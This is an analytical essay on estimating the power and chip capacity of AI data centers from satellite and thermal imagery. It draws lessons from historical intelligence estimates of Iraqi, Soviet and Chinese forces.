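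The model's range can be wide. For the older Colossus site, the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations gave about 200 to 500 MW, against a published 300 MW. The federation also used images to compare two substations there. The local utility had said that one could supply 150 MW, and the other looked about the same size, so the federation inferred 150 MW for that one too. The utility's announcements roughly confirmed this. This method works well where a utility has published the capacity of a similar substation nearby, and poorly elsewhere.

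The evidence therefore favors the federation over Heim and Pilz on whether images can give a rough idea of power. But all of these figures are for power capacity. Heim and Pilz doubted that images reveal how much power a site actually uses, and matching a disclosed capacity doesn't resolve that doubt.

All the accuracy figures also assume that the analyst has identified the cooling equipment correctly. When Epoch AI's staff mistook Fairwater's air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, they got 1.5 GW, about four times the 369 MW of IT power that Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives for the first building.

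The mistake was easy to make because Fairwater's fans are close in size to those on Omaha's cooling towers. Fairwater has 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*. But the two kinds of equipment remove very different amounts of heat. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about as much heat as warming 240 kilograms of air by 10°C. Fairwater cools water in a closed loop and evaporates none, so it needs many more fans to remove the same heat. Epoch AI no longer lists the cooling model among its sources for the site and relies instead on company disclosures, permits and chip data.

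### Horinger

In November 2026, Epoch AI researchers applied the method to Huawei's data center campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where they had far less documentation. Huawei is China's biggest designer of AI chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the campus's power from high-resolution satellite images. The estimate relies mainly on the cooling model, which was one of six sources at Abilene.

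The campus has three zones, West, South and North, which construction crews began clearing in October 2023. The zones have nearly identical three-story buildings, so an estimate based on floor area would have treated them alike. But the North zone has far fewer cooling towers. In an image from August 18, 2026, one of its buildings had three towers and several small chillers on the roof, and another had no visible cooling equipment. Neither had changed for at least six months. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so they need more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that the North buildings probably did not contain powerful AI chips and left the zone out of their estimate.

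That left two apparently finished buildings in the West zone and two in the South, all with dense cooling equipment. The model estimated their combined IT power at 286 MW. Huawei's documents also indicated that the campus uses servers designed mainly for training and running large models, which supported the view that much of the campus is for AI.

Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what appeared to be condensed water vapor above at least one cooling tower. In another, several fans had colored "ghosts", which indicate that the blades were moving. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of operations to June 2025 for the first building, May 2026 for the second and August 2026 for the third. The fourth showed no signs of operation. A local government notice implied that it was complete but not yet running in September, and Epoch AI expects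 it to start in December.

Before converting the 286 MW into chips, Epoch AI multiplies it by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area. This gives about 216 MW for the four buildings and 170 MW for the three in operation. Cottier and Bye inferred from Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months for delivery and installation, that the three operating buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. They count a 910C as 0.76 of an H100, based on Huawei's disclosures. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

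The top of that interval is almost four times the bottom. With Epoch AI's usual accuracy, uncertainty about power alone would give a range of roughly 53,000 to 125,000. The rest of the width presumably comes from uncertainty about the chips and how full the halls are. The occupancy rate is an average for the whole district, and a company's flagship AI halls may be fuller. If they were full, the central estimate would be about 107,000 instead of 81,000, and images of the roof would not show the difference.

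Cottier and Bye checked the result against Huawei's total sales. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would hold about 11 percent of them. That share is believable for a flagship site, but the check is weak because the researchers had used the same sales estimates to decide which chips were in the halls, and because any share from 5 to 20 percent would have looked reasonable.

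On these figures, Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI put at 1.11 million H100-equivalents. The interval for Horinger corresponds to about 3 to 13 percent. By early December, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1.475 million, which lowers the central figure to 5.5 percent. The sites are much closer in power, since Horinger's 170 MW is 18 percent of the 946 MW listed for Colossus 2 when it had 1.11 million H100-equivalents. Most of the remaining gap comes from the chips, because Epoch AI credits Colossus 2 with almost 2.5 times as much computing capacity per megawatt. The comparison therefore depends heavily on Epoch AI being right about which chips Huawei installed. It probably is, since Huawei makes its own chips and US export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's.

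The same caution applies to any Chinese site known mainly by its power. In August 2026 the AI company Z.ai reportedly started up a 1 GW data center with only Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* warns that comparing raw power makes the site look stronger against American sites than it is. If the whole gigawatt were IT power, the site would have about 480,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger's ratio of compute to power and more than 1.2 million at Abilene's.

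### What a chip count leaves out

H100-equivalents measure how fast chips could run if they did nothing but arithmetic. In practice chips wait for data from memory, storage and each other, so the connections between them affect how much of that speed a training run can use. Satellite images can show Microsoft's storage and general computing building at Fairwater, which is as long as five football fields according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure*, but they can't show the network.

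An analyst also can't assume that all the chips at a site work together. Epoch AI groups buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart into one data center, whether or not a network connects them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that owners can divide a site among several customers or jobs. Colossus 2 serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as well as its owner. Its total of over a million H100-equivalents is therefore an upper limit on what one training run there could use.

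Software also probably lowers the usable capacity of Chinese sites more than American ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips when they can get them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. But Z.ai reportedly trained GLM-5.2, which topped the rankings of openly available models in June 2026, entirely on Huawei chips. Weak software therefore raises costs and causes delays but doesn't rule out frontier-scale training, and its effect is shrinking. Somala and Bye's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) reports that Huawei plans to connect far more chips into one system and improve the software.

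Comparing chips in one number format also hides some differences. Epoch AI uses 8-bit arithmetic because it suits training, but chips that answer users' questions often use 4-bit numbers. The B200 can do twice as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, while the H100's data sheet lists no 4-bit speed. For answering questions, a B200 could therefore match four or five H100s instead of two and a half.

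Epoch AI's forecast for Horinger may contain a similar distortion. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 a sixth building, with Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips, will add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100-equivalents. That is little more than half the computing per megawatt that it estimates for the 910C. Huawei is unlikely to have made its newer chip less efficient, so either the forecast allows too much power or peak 8-bit speed doesn't capture some of the improvements.

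The formulas also don't account for improvements in algorithms. If developers learned to train the same model with half as many operations, the 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger could do as much training as 162,000 could before, but Epoch AI's estimate would stay the same.

Analysts also can't tell from capacity alone how hard the chips are working. Epoch AI reports that AI data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Even a chip drawing full power may be repeating work lost in a crash.

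## Judging whether a site is operating

A capacity estimate gives the most a site could do. To know what the site is doing, an analyst has to establish whether it is finished, whether its equipment is running, and what the equipment is working on. Photographs are strong evidence about construction, weaker evidence about whether equipment is running, and almost no evidence about what it is working on. In 2002 American agencies used photographs of trucks to infer what Iraqi factories were making, and they were wrong.

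### Iraq's ammunition depots

The agencies had reason to expect concealment because they had failed to recognize most of Iraq's nuclear sites before the 1991 war. In 1995 Iraq admitted to extensive research on the nerve agent VX, but only after Hussein Kamil, a senior official, defected. Analysts learned not to be much reassured by a lack of evidence. In 1999 they told Congress that they had no direct evidence that Iraq had rebuilt its weapons programs since late 1998, but that "given its past behavior, this type of activity must be regarded as likely," as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment.

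Until early 2002, US intelligence analysts were fairly cautious about Iraq's chemical weapons. They estimated a stock of 10 to 100 metric tons and saw no sign that Iraq had restarted large-scale production. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 raised the figure to at least 100 tons and possibly 500, with much of it added in the previous year. It also stated without qualification that Iraq was again making mustard gas and several nerve agents.

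The main new evidence was truck traffic. From March 2002, analysts saw trucks moving material in and out of about 11 ammunition depots and other suspect sites. Some were "Samarra-type" tankers, which had regularly accompanied Iraqi chemical shipments in the 1980s and during the Gulf War. They also saw unusual security patterns and, at one site, freshly graded topsoil, which they took as an attempt to hide something.

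They then inferred from the tankers that the cargo was chemical munitions, from the number of shipments that the army already had such munitions, and from the army having them that Iraq must have restarted production within the past year. If each step had an 80 percent chance of being right, given the one before, the conclusion would have a 51 percent chance (0.8^3). The drafters did not allow for the way uncertainty compounds across the steps.

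The tonnage estimate was based even less on observed activity. The drafters calculated it from gaps in Iraqi records, the capacity of Iraq's chemical plants and, for the upper figure, the size of the stock before 1991. They also treated new chlorine production capacity as suspicious, but Iraq was short of chlorine, and many of its chemical plants were running at less than half capacity because of poor maintenance.

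After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country for weapons, investigated 11 sites with suspect traffic. It inspected the two with the strongest prewar signs in depth and found no chemical munitions at either. American imagery analysts re-examined their pictures of the Al Musayyib barracks, another leading suspect site, in light of interviews with its former commanders, and concluded that the trucks had been doing ordinary maintenance and supply work. Tankers of this kind can also carry water or fight fires.

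The group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and it found no credible sign of production after that. The CIA reached much the same view in *Iraq: No Large-Scale Chemical Warfare Efforts Since Early 1990s*, which the Senate Intelligence Committee (2006) included in an appendix to a later report. *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the committee had already found in July 2004 that the estimate's main judgments on Iraqi weapons "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting."

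### More pictures or more trucks

Analysts believed the traffic had increased in 2002, but satellites were also taking more pictures. Until 2000, American satellites photographed Iraq mainly to support the aircraft patrolling its no-fly zones. In 2001 and 2002 the United States more than doubled its photography of suspected weapons sites, and it expanded coverage in March 2002, when the new traffic seemed to begin. Satellites had rarely photographed Al Musayyib before then, because nobody had linked it to chemical or biological weapons. Some of the analysts counting the trucks did not know that coverage had changed.

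When there are few images of a site, it is easy to mistake an increase in imagery for an increase in activity. Suppose trucks are visible at a depot one day in ten, every year. Three pictures in one year will show them 0.3 times on average, and there is a 73 percent chance (0.9^3) that no picture shows them. Thirty pictures the next year will show them 3 times on average, and there is a 96 percent chance that at least one picture does. Someone comparing the two years would probably see trucks only in the second, although the traffic had not changed.

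Analysts can correct for this by dividing the number of sightings by the number of pictures, but a rate based on few pictures is imprecise. If a depot had trucks on 63 percent of days, three pictures taken on random days would all show none 5 percent of the time (0.37^3). With 95 percent confidence, then, three empty pictures show only that trucks were there on fewer than 63 percent of days. Thirty empty pictures lower that limit to about 10 percent. With only three old pictures, an analyst could detect only an enormous increase, however many new ones there were.

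The calculation also assumes that the pictures were taken on random days, which is rarely true. Many imaging satellites pass over a place at about the same time of day, and analysts tend to order more pictures of places where they have just seen something.

The same problem affects data center opening dates, which Epoch AI inferred at Horinger from signs such as vapor and moving fans. Suppose a running building shows such a sign in one picture out of three, and an analyst gets one picture a month. On average, the first sighting will come about two and a half months after the building starts running. With weekly pictures, the delay falls to about two and a half weeks. An analyst who switched from monthly to weekly pictures might wrongly conclude that the owner had begun opening halls faster. Weather adds a seasonal error, since vapor is easiest to see in cool, damp air.

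### China's missile silos

In 2021, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists used a clip from Chinese state television to locate a missile training area where builders had covered new silos with inflatable domes. The domes kept out the desert weather and hid the work from satellites, but they were easy to recognize from above. *Eyes in the Sky*, by Kristensen's colleague Matt Korda (2026), recounts how other researchers used them within a month to find three more fields with room for 320 silos. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, quickly confirmed the finds.

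*Nuclear Arsenal of China*, a page on GlobalMilitary.net, lists 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 near Yulin. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* adds 30 new silos at older fields, for a total of 350 new launchers.

There is little dispute about how many silos China has dug, but much more about how many contain missiles. In its 2024 report on China's military, the Pentagon stated that China had loaded at least some of them. In the next report, dated December 23, 2025, it said China had likely loaded more than 100, which is the latest US government figure. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, wrote that the federation's team regularly checks the three fields in commercial images and had not found enough evidence to corroborate that figure. Korda thought the Pentagon might be relying mainly on human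 sources or intercepted communications. In a May radio report carried by WLRN (2026), Korda still could not confirm that China had armed any of the fields.

Outside researchers using commercial imagery reported construction before the Pentagon did so publicly, but the Pentagon was first to report loading. The Pentagon first gave the location and layout of the three fields in its December report, according to The Washington Times (2025), four years after researchers began publishing both.

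A closed silo looks the same full or empty, so analysts watch for the large trucks that deliver missiles. But trucks also bring repair crews. The Pentagon reported that corruption in procurement had led to faulty silo lids, and Kristensen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* that repairs could explain the extra activity they had seen at several of the silos. Counting every truck as a missile delivery would repeat the mistake about the Samarra tankers.

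Better coverage can help with part of this. Korda writes that some commercial fleets can now photograph the whole globe every day at a resolution of 50 centimeters. Satellite radar can also detect tiny changes in the ground between two images of the same place, such as the marks that heavy vehicles leave on a dirt road. This reduces the sampling problem because the marks show that someone drove past between the two images, even if no satellite was overhead at the time, though they don't show what the vehicle carried.

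The uncertainty about loading affects estimates of China's whole arsenal. In 2025 Kristensen and colleagues could reproduce the Pentagon's total of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 to the new silos. In *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (Kristensen and colleagues, 2026), they list 320 launchers for the silo-based missile but only 150 warheads, about a quarter of their estimated total of 620, because they think China has made about half of the warheads it will eventually assign to the missile. They still consider it an open question how many silos China will load.

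*China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, 2026) describes satellite images of more than 80 pads that mobile missile launchers and air-defense batteries might use. The security analysts who examined the images for Reuters also saw bunkers and communications sites, but could only suggest what they were for.

### Ajman and Memphis

Pictures of data centers are also most useful during construction. In October 2024 the Emirati data center company Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a site in Ajman with 20 halls of 5 MW each. A free satellite image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed soil, so the announcement was accurate. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with an image from April 3 that showed unfinished foundations.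 The steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures," as the federation allows, but its schedule also slipped. It first promised to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, within 15 months. By April it expected to finish an initial phase in December 2026, about 26 months after construction began, which is normal for the industry. An analyst who trusted the first announcement would have added 100 MW to the country's total more than a year too early.

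Images can rule out operation more reliably than they can confirm it. A hall without a roof is almost certainly not running AI chips, but a finished hall may still lack chips or a grid connection.

The important pictures of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis were taken from an airplane. In 2024, xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines there. Aerial photographs from the spring of 2025 showed 35, which the federation calls a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. In July, the authorities approved 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October 19 showed 12.

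This case was easy because the permit limited the number of turbines, which stand outdoors where anyone can count them. The photographs showed how many turbines xAI had installed, but an ordinary photograph is poor evidence of how many were running. The October count shows only that xAI was under its limit that day, and someone would have to keep taking pictures to know whether it stayed there.

### Heat seen from orbit

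Running machines give off heat, so thermal cameras might show what ordinary photographs miss, as a U-2's infrared sensors did at Lanzhou. In December 2025 SatVu, which sells thermal images from its own satellites, released an image of a site in Rockdale, Texas, with 3.5-meter pixels. SatVu (2025) claimed that the image clearly showed which chillers, transformers and electrical yards were active and which were dormant.

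SatVu, which sells thermal imagery, advertised its image of a bitcoin mine as showing "true operational activity inside" the building. A thermal camera measures only the temperature of outside surfaces, and SatVu published no power readings from the site to check its claim against. Mining machines usually run at full power or not at all, so telling active from dormant sections should be easier there than at an AI data center, which usually runs at partial load.

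Estimating a data hall's power use from its surface temperature is hard because little of the heat leaves as infrared radiation. Suppose the roof and cooling equipment of a 100 MW hall cover 10,000 square meters and are 10°C warmer than their surroundings. At ordinary temperatures they radiate roughly 6 extra watts per square meter for each degree, or about 0.6 MW in total. Moving air and water vapor carry away the other 99 percent. To estimate the load, an analyst would have to model the wind, the outdoor temperature and the sun's heating of the roof, and small errors in any of these could change the estimate by more than the difference between a busy hall and a half-idle one.

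Resolution is another limit. Even the 6.1-meter fans at Microsoft's Fairwater site would each be less than two pixels wide. The small fans on air-cooled chillers are usually about a meter across, so several would blur together in one pixel.

SatVu's claim is still believable for whole buildings or large blocks of equipment, especially at night, when the sun is not heating the roof. The federation lists thermal images as a topic for future research and notes that SatVu launched a second satellite with the same resolution in March 2026. A convincing test would compare thermal images of several AI data centers with metered power from the same hours, without telling the analysts the readings in advance.

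### What the chips are doing

Even if a thermal image proved that a 100 MW hall with about 71,000 H100s was running at full power, it would not show what the chips were doing. The hall would give off the same amount of heat whether they were training a single frontier model, answering questions from millions of users or running hundreds of small experiments.

Training a model and serving users differ outwardly mainly in how power use changes over time. Chips training one model work in step, so their power use rises and falls together within seconds, and the run continues day and night for weeks. Demand from users tends to peak during the day and fall at night. Someone metering the power line might be able to tell these patterns apart. But some developers already make chips do dummy calculations during pauses in training to avoid sudden swings in demand on the grid, and an operator could do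 the same to disguise the pattern. A satellite image captures only one moment, and the cooling system smooths out changes in heat that last only seconds.

An idle hall should be easier to identify, because chips at rest use a small fraction of their full power. A partly idle hall is harder to identify, because an owner who left a third of the chips unused could spread the work across the building, and every cooling unit would still be warm.

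A picture of a running site also gives no lower limit on how much training it has done. At the efficiency assumed earlier, the hall's chips could perform 10^25 operations in about five days. An analyst who knew only that the hall had run at full power all year could not tell whether it had completed more than 70 training runs of that size or none.

The upper limit can still be useful for a new or small site. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would need about 70 days to perform 10^25 operations. If images from eight weeks ago showed builders still putting on the roof, the cluster could not yet have finished a run of that size.

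## Adding up a national total and forecasting it

Governments usually want to know a rival's total capacity, both now and several years ahead, because their own programs take that long to build. American agencies forecast Soviet forces every year from the 1950s on. Their forecasts in a single document could be four times the true figure for one kind of missile and less than half the true figure for another.

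### The bomber gap

At an air display in Moscow in July 1955, Western military attachés saw many more Bison jet bombers than they had expected. By the usual account, ten flew over, circled out of sight and came back with eight more, so observers counted 28 aircraft when there were only 18. American analysts concluded that the factory was already in full production.

With little other evidence, analysts forecast the size of the Soviet bomber fleet by assuming how quickly factory output would grow and how many bombers Soviet planners wanted. The assumed growth accounts for most of such a forecast. For illustration, a factory that makes three bombers a month builds 180 in five years, but it builds 540 if its monthly output rises by three each year. A count of the first year's aircraft would be the same in both cases.

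From 1955 to 1957, US intelligence agencies projected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 equipped as refueling tankers. Raymond Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, blames the overestimate on thin information about Soviet aviation and mistaken assumptions about what Soviet planners thought they needed. The CIA at first accepted the Air Force's projections. The U-2 began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956, and CIA analysts used its photographs to study the aircraft factories. By 1958 the bomber gap had disappeared from the estimates.

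The agencies overestimated the number of weapons that could reach the United States and underestimated the number that could reach only Europe and Asia. In the 1960s they began to underestimate ICBMs as well. The figures below come from Garthoff's review.

| Date of forecast | What the agencies forecast | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–57 | Heavy bombers | 700–800 | 150, plus 50 tankers |
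| 1954 | Tankers by 1959 | 850 | about 70 |
| 1954–57 | Medium jet bombers by 1958 | about 700 | over 1,400 by 1960 |
| 1960 | Launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, from mid-1961 | 250 | 709 at the peak |
| 1963 | ICBM launchers, mid-1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| 1964 | ICBM launchers, mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | ICBM launchers, mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |

Garthoff attributes the errors about Europe to mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that the other side shares one's own priorities. American planners cared most about the balance between the two homelands. Soviet planners had NATO's bombers and missiles close to their borders and built forces to strike them.

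These errors can cancel out in a total. In February 1960 the agencies forecast 350 to 450 ICBM launchers for mid-1963 and a steady 250 launchers for shorter-range missiles, or 600 to 700 altogether. By 1963 the Soviet Union had 91 ICBM launchers and about 600 for shorter-range missiles, or roughly 690. The total was within the forecast range, although the ICBM forecast was about four to five times the true number and the shorter-range forecast was less than half the true number.

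### Fifty-one predictions

By the 1970s many critics of American defense spending held that the Pentagon regularly exaggerated Soviet forces and that this drove the arms race. In a 1976 article, reprinted in Zarate and Sokolski's *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested the claim of exaggeration by collecting the long-range predictions of Soviet missiles and bombers in the defense secretary's annual reports to Congress from 1962 to 1972. These reports gave dates and numbers precise enough to be proved wrong, and the secretaries used them to justify their programs.

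Most of the predictions that the secretary gave Congress had a low and a high figure. In 51 predictions, the low figure never exceeded the number that the Soviet Union actually deployed, and the midpoint exceeded it only twice. The high figure reached the actual number nine times and was too low the other 42 times.

If the ranges were meant to contain the true figure 80 percent of the time, about five of the 51 high figures should have been too low. But the predictions were not independent, because the secretaries made new ones each year about the same few weapons, often for the same dates and with much the same view of Soviet aims. The actual count is therefore strong evidence that the agencies held a wrong assumption for a decade, but much weaker evidence that analysts tend to guess low.

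The assumption is plain in the October 1963 estimate, published in Foreign Relations of the United States as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963). Its drafters saw no sign that Moscow wanted to match American numbers, and they thought a moderate force would be enough for deterrence. They correctly suggested that a smaller ICBM in hardened silos might enter service in 1966 or 1967. Their high forecast was a little over 200 launchers of a new type by mid-1969, but the Soviet Union eventually built 1,030 for the SS-11, its new smaller missile. The drafters had a good idea of what Soviet engineers would build but underestimated how many missiles Soviet leaders wanted.

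### The replies to Wohlstetter

Michael Nacht, an arms control scholar, replied that the predictions had improved over the decade. The ratio of predicted to actual missiles did rise for a time, but Wohlstetter argued that this comparison hides the error. If a rival adds 100 missiles every year and a forecaster always expects 10, the first year's forecast is 10 percent of the actual total. In the tenth year, the forecaster counts the 900 missiles already there, adds 10 and gets 91 percent of the actual total, even though the forecast of new missiles is no more accurate than before.

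A fairer test compares only the predicted and actual additions, so Wohlstetter excluded silos that were already finished or under construction at the time of each forecast. On this measure, the median forecast of new ICBM silos was 34 percent of the actual number, and the ratio fell by about eight percentage points a year.

Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone objected that Wohlstetter was attacking a straw man, since no serious analyst believed the Pentagon always overestimated. Wohlstetter answered with quotations, including Stone's own statement that the Pentagon "invariably exaggerates the Soviet threat." The quotations answered the straw-man charge, but the more important question was whether 1962 to 1972 were typical years.

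Wohlstetter had defensible reasons for choosing this decade, since the reports were public and consistent, but it is not representative. It begins just after the missile gap and leaves out the bomber gap. Later estimates also erred in the opposite direction. Garthoff reports that the estimates issued each year from 1974 through 1986 overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize its strategic forces. In 1972 the agencies had also expected a new heavy bomber in 1978, but the first few appeared in 1988.

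The choice of which weapons to count also matters. Wohlstetter counted offensive missiles and bombers but left out defenses. In the late 1960s the agencies suggested that the Soviet Union might deploy up to 7,000 launchers for anti-missile interceptors. It deployed them only around Moscow, and a treaty later limited each side to 100 launchers.

In an article in The New York Review of Books, a former special assistant to President Eisenhower used the missile defense scare to argue the opposite, that Soviet forces had rarely turned out larger than the worst case in American estimates. Wohlstetter's count shows this was false for offensive weapons in the 1960s, and the article concedes that American intelligence significantly underestimated the growth of the ICBM force for several years.

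Wohlstetter's main finding holds for the decade and the weapons he studied. Garthoff reviewed a different set of documents, the intelligence estimates, and also found that ICBM forecasts were too low from 1963 on. The CIA's own reviewers agreed. They wrote in a 1976 study, which Garthoff reprints, that the estimates of the mid and late 1960s had not conveyed how determined the Soviets were to build a large force. But neither side in the dispute found a rule for deciding which way to correct the next estimate.

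### Fear of the last mistake

Budget interests partly explain the direction of the errors. The Air Force wanted bombers and missiles, and its intelligence staff usually gave the highest figures for Soviet ones. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to hold spending down. In January 1964 he warned Congress that the agencies had consistently overestimated Soviet ICBMs, citing three forecasts from the missile gap. The forecast for 1967 that he was presenting had a midpoint that proved 120 silos too low.

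Wohlstetter also compared the Air Force's forecasts with the official ones. In 1962 the Air Force's forecast was well above those of the other agencies, but it came down over the next few years. By the autumn of 1967 the Air Force had accepted the other agencies' forecast, on the condition that the Soviets would put multiple warheads on their missiles. The Soviet Union had added about 380 silos in the year before, so the evidence was beginning to favor the Air Force's earlier, higher forecasts just as it gave them up.

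Wohlstetter thought the embarrassment of the missile gap had made high estimates disreputable, though he doubted this alone could explain errors that lasted so long. Garthoff describes the opposite reaction later, after the agencies had missed the ICBM buildup. Concern about Soviet strength grew and increasingly centered on what the new missiles could do.

Launcher numbers became much easier to forecast after 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of missile launchers in the first agreement of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In a later review of its forecasts, the CIA credited the SALT limits with making its projections of launcher numbers accurate through the 1970s. Forecasters no longer had to guess how many launchers Soviet leaders wanted, only whether they would keep to the limit.

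### Team B and missile accuracy

In 1976 several members of a board that advised the president on intelligence complained that the estimates were too complacent. The CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let an outside panel, known as Team B, write a competing assessment from the same secret data. Its members were chosen for their more skeptical view of Soviet aims. They concluded that the Soviet Union might soon expect to have enough superiority to challenge the West directly, and their main conclusions quickly leaked to the press.

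Garthoff, who had worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA, judges that nearly all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. The panel expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It also expected a mobile missile defense system that never appeared. When the panel found no evidence of a new way to detect submarines, it treated the lack of evidence as an ominous sign that one might exist. An empty search should instead lower the odds that something exists, as the calculation for missile sites showed.

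The main technical dispute was about how accurate Soviet missiles were. If they were accurate enough, they could destroy American ICBMs in their silos. Analysts measure accuracy by the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. Photographs could show how many silos the Soviet Union had, but analysts had to infer accuracy from radar and other signals during flight tests.

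In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) compared US estimates of Soviet missiles with Soviet documents kept by Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the defense industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. US intelligence knew the number of missiles well but overestimated their accuracy. It estimated that half the warheads on the multiple-warhead missiles deployed from 1974 would land within 470 meters of their targets, and after Team B it used about 400 meters. The Soviet figure was 650 to 700 meters. For the improved missiles first tested in 1977, the US figure was 220 to 280 meters and the Soviet figure was 350 to 430. The Soviet tests also covered a shorter distance than a wartime flight, so accuracy in a war might have been worse.

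A modest error in accuracy makes a large difference to the threat. In a standard formula, the chance that a warhead destroys a silo is

1 − 0.5^((R / C)²)

where R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo and C is the accuracy radius. If both are 250 meters, one warhead has a 50 percent chance and two have a 75 percent chance, which is about what US intelligence estimated in 1981 for two warheads against an American silo. If C is really 400 meters, two warheads have a chance of only 42 percent. Of 1,000 silos, about 580 would survive instead of 250. Podvig's fuller calculation found that the Soviet Union barely reached by 1991 the capability that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier.

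The agencies also thought Soviet silos were far stronger than they were. They estimated that the silos could withstand 5,000 pounds per square inch or more, but the strongest could withstand 1,500, and about 40 percent could withstand no more than 150. This error made the Soviet force seem better able to survive an attack and, together with the errors about accuracy, supported the case for new American missiles.

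Podvig and Garthoff disagree about how much Team B influenced the official figures. Podvig links the change from 470 to 400 meters to Team B but considers the change small. Garthoff thinks the later and larger change came from the 1977 and 1978 flight tests, which went better than analysts expected. The dates support Garthoff's explanation of the larger change. Either way, the extra scrutiny did not bring the estimates closer to the truth, because neither side had a direct measurement.

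### What adding up leaves in place

A national total should be more reliable than the estimate for any one site if the errors at different sites are independent. Epoch AI's accuracy for single data centers corresponds to a typical error of about 26 percent. With independent errors of that size at 50 equal sites, the total would typically be off by about 4 percent.

But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because analysts use the same cooling model, overhead factors and sales data for many sites. If ρ is the correlation between the errors at any two sites, and n is the number of sites, the typical error of the total is

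26 percent × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

With 50 sites, a correlation of only 0.2 between the sites' errors raises the error in the national total from 4 to 12 percent. With 500 sites, it is still about 12 percent. At a correlation of 1, it is the full 26 percent for any number of sites.

In 1960 Khrushchev said that the Soviet armed forces had 3.6 million people, while the American estimate at the time was 4.3 million. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, ordered a review, and the agencies concluded that Khrushchev was substantially correct. According to Garthoff, the estimate of about 175 army divisions was probably sound. But analysts had assumed that the divisions averaged 70 percent of full strength, and the real average was about half that, so counting the divisions more carefully would not have fixed the total. The divisions analysts could observe closely were in East Germany, and Soviet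 commanders kept those unusually full.

For AI, the equivalent is an assumption about which chips a site uses. At the VNET campus in Inner Mongolia, the same power would support 2.2 times as many H100-equivalents with recent Nvidia chips as with the Huawei chips that Epoch AI assumes. Suppose an analyst assumed Huawei chips at every site in China, but a third of the total power went to Nvidia chips. The true total would be 1.4 times the estimate, even if the analyst had found every site and measured its power exactly.

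### China's total

Published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Their own total, built up from more than 1,000 facilities and over 60 operators, is over 24 gigawatts (GW). They put the United States at 56 GW by the end of 2026.

SemiAnalysis has a commercial reason to stress the confusion, because its article advertises a paid database of Chinese data centers. This is no reason to reject the figure, and counting individual buildings is in principle better than guessing from national statistics. But outsiders can't check the list of buildings without paying for it.

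Part of the 15-fold spread may come from counting different things. Everlyn and colleagues leave out about 20 GW of projects with dates and another 30 GW that companies have only announced. Including both would triple their total to about 74 GW. Mistaking a site's total power for its IT power can add 40 percent. If, for illustration, AI made up a third of the capacity, counting only AI would divide the total by three. Together these differences could produce a 13-fold spread from one list of buildings, without any mistake in measurement.

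The 24 GW covers data centers of every kind, and Everlyn and colleagues have not yet separated out AI capacity. They also describe vacancy as high, so many of the buildings are partly empty. Applying Horinger's ratio of chips to power to the whole 24 GW would give more than 11 million H100-equivalents, which is far too many.

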